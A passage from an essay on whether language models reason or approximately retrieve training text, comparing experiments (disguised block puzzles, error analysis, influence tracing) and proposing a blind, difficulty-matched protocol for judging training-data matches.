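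GPT-4 could often combine five skills, which Yu, Arora and colleagues took as a sign that it went beyond repeating its training text. If the skills are rare enough, this answers the versions of the objection that require the particular combination to have been in the data. It doesn't answer the method version, because the training data contained plenty of metaphors and fallacies, though the model still had to fit them together.

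### Approximate retrieval

A lookup table needs an entry for every question, but a system that retrieves texts approximately can work with far fewer. Kambhampati's description of language models as approximate retrieval is therefore harder to refute by counting. In the weak form of this description, the model finds the most similar training text and swaps a few words. The programming exercise about zeros and ones is already hard to explain this way, because the similar text is about sums.

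In the strongest form of the objection, the model stores fragments of many texts, including general procedures, and retrieves them by abstract similarity as well as by wording. It blends several fragments, giving the most similar ones the most weight, and repeats this at every step of a long solution. Its output becomes part of the next search, so a chain of ordinary retrievals can produce a text that nobody has written before. Such a chain might even have produced the proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture.

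Retrieving procedures can help a model reason. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) broke worked solutions into 32 million pairs of a small question and a routine for answering it. Models did better when they could look up relevant routines while they reasoned. But the model still had to recognize which small question it was facing and apply the routine to the case at hand. We would normally say that a student who can do this with a good handbook knows the method.

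What, then, does approximate retrieval predict that "the model learned a method" does not? Here are some candidates.

| Experiment | If the model retrieves similar texts | If the model learned a method |
|---|---|---|
| Compare problems with equally many steps, some common in the data and some rare | Lower scores on the rare ones | Similar scores |
| Disguise a familiar problem with unfamiliar names | Scores fall sharply | Scores fall only if the new version is harder to read |
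| Look at the wrong answers | They often fit a similar, more familiar problem | They are mostly slips in single steps |
| Remove the most similar texts and train again | A large drop, even if many other texts show the method | A small drop |

Kambhampati and his colleagues ran the second experiment by giving GPT-4 puzzles about stacking blocks, then replacing the names of the objects and actions with misleading words. GPT-4's score collapsed, as the retrieval view predicts. OpenAI's later o1 model did much better on the disguised puzzles, though still worse than on the plain ones. The evidence from wrong answers is mixed. On the hand-written problems by Huang and colleagues, misapplying a familiar solution explained many of o1-mini's errors, but probably not most of them.

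These experiments count against only the weaker forms of the retrieval explanation. In the strongest form, the model retrieves procedures by abstract similarity, so new names shouldn't matter much, and neither should removing a few texts, as long as others show the same procedure. This form makes the same predictions as the view that the model learned a method, so test scores can't settle any remaining disagreement about whether to call this reasoning.

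Tracing an answer back to training documents can't settle the question either. An influence ranking always has documents at the top, because even a model that can add perfectly had to learn addition from something. Both sides agree that answers depend on training documents. They disagree about whether an answer depends on a few documents close to the question or on many that share only a procedure with it. The results of Ruis and colleagues support the second view, at least for very simple mathematics.

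### Agreeing on what counts as similar

Both sides could avoid much of this argument by deciding what "something like it" means before they test a model. Otherwise the objection is again only a claim that some text exists somewhere.

The categories that Spiesberger and colleagues gave their judge are a reasonable starting point. The training text may pose the same problem, a more general one that includes it, only a part of it, or a different problem that shares a technique. The sceptic would choose the loosest relation that counts as a match, and then predict that the model fails on problems without one. The two sides would also agree on which datasets to search and how many texts to check per problem, because a deeper search finds more matches.

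The people who label the pairs shouldn't know which problems the model solved, because they may look harder for a match when it succeeded. They should also label some decoys, in which a problem is paired with a random text on the same subject, to find out how often they see a match where there is none.

Even a careful comparison can mislead if the matched problems are easier. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easy CodeForces problems were more likely to have near-duplicates than hard ones. Suppose a test has 100 problems with a match, of which 80 are easy, and 100 without, of which 20 are easy. A model that solves 90% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, whether or not there is a match, would score

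with a match: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

without a match: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%

The matches had no effect, even though the 30-point difference looks like strong support for the sceptic. The comparison has to be between problems of equal difficulty, preferably measured by how many people solved them.

Only the developer of a closed model can search its training data, but the developer could publish the number of matches in each category without releasing the data. Outsiders could at least search a large open corpus, which will share much of its web text with the closed model's training data. If the model solves problems that have no match under the agreed standard, the sceptic can propose a looser standard, but should then test it on new problems.
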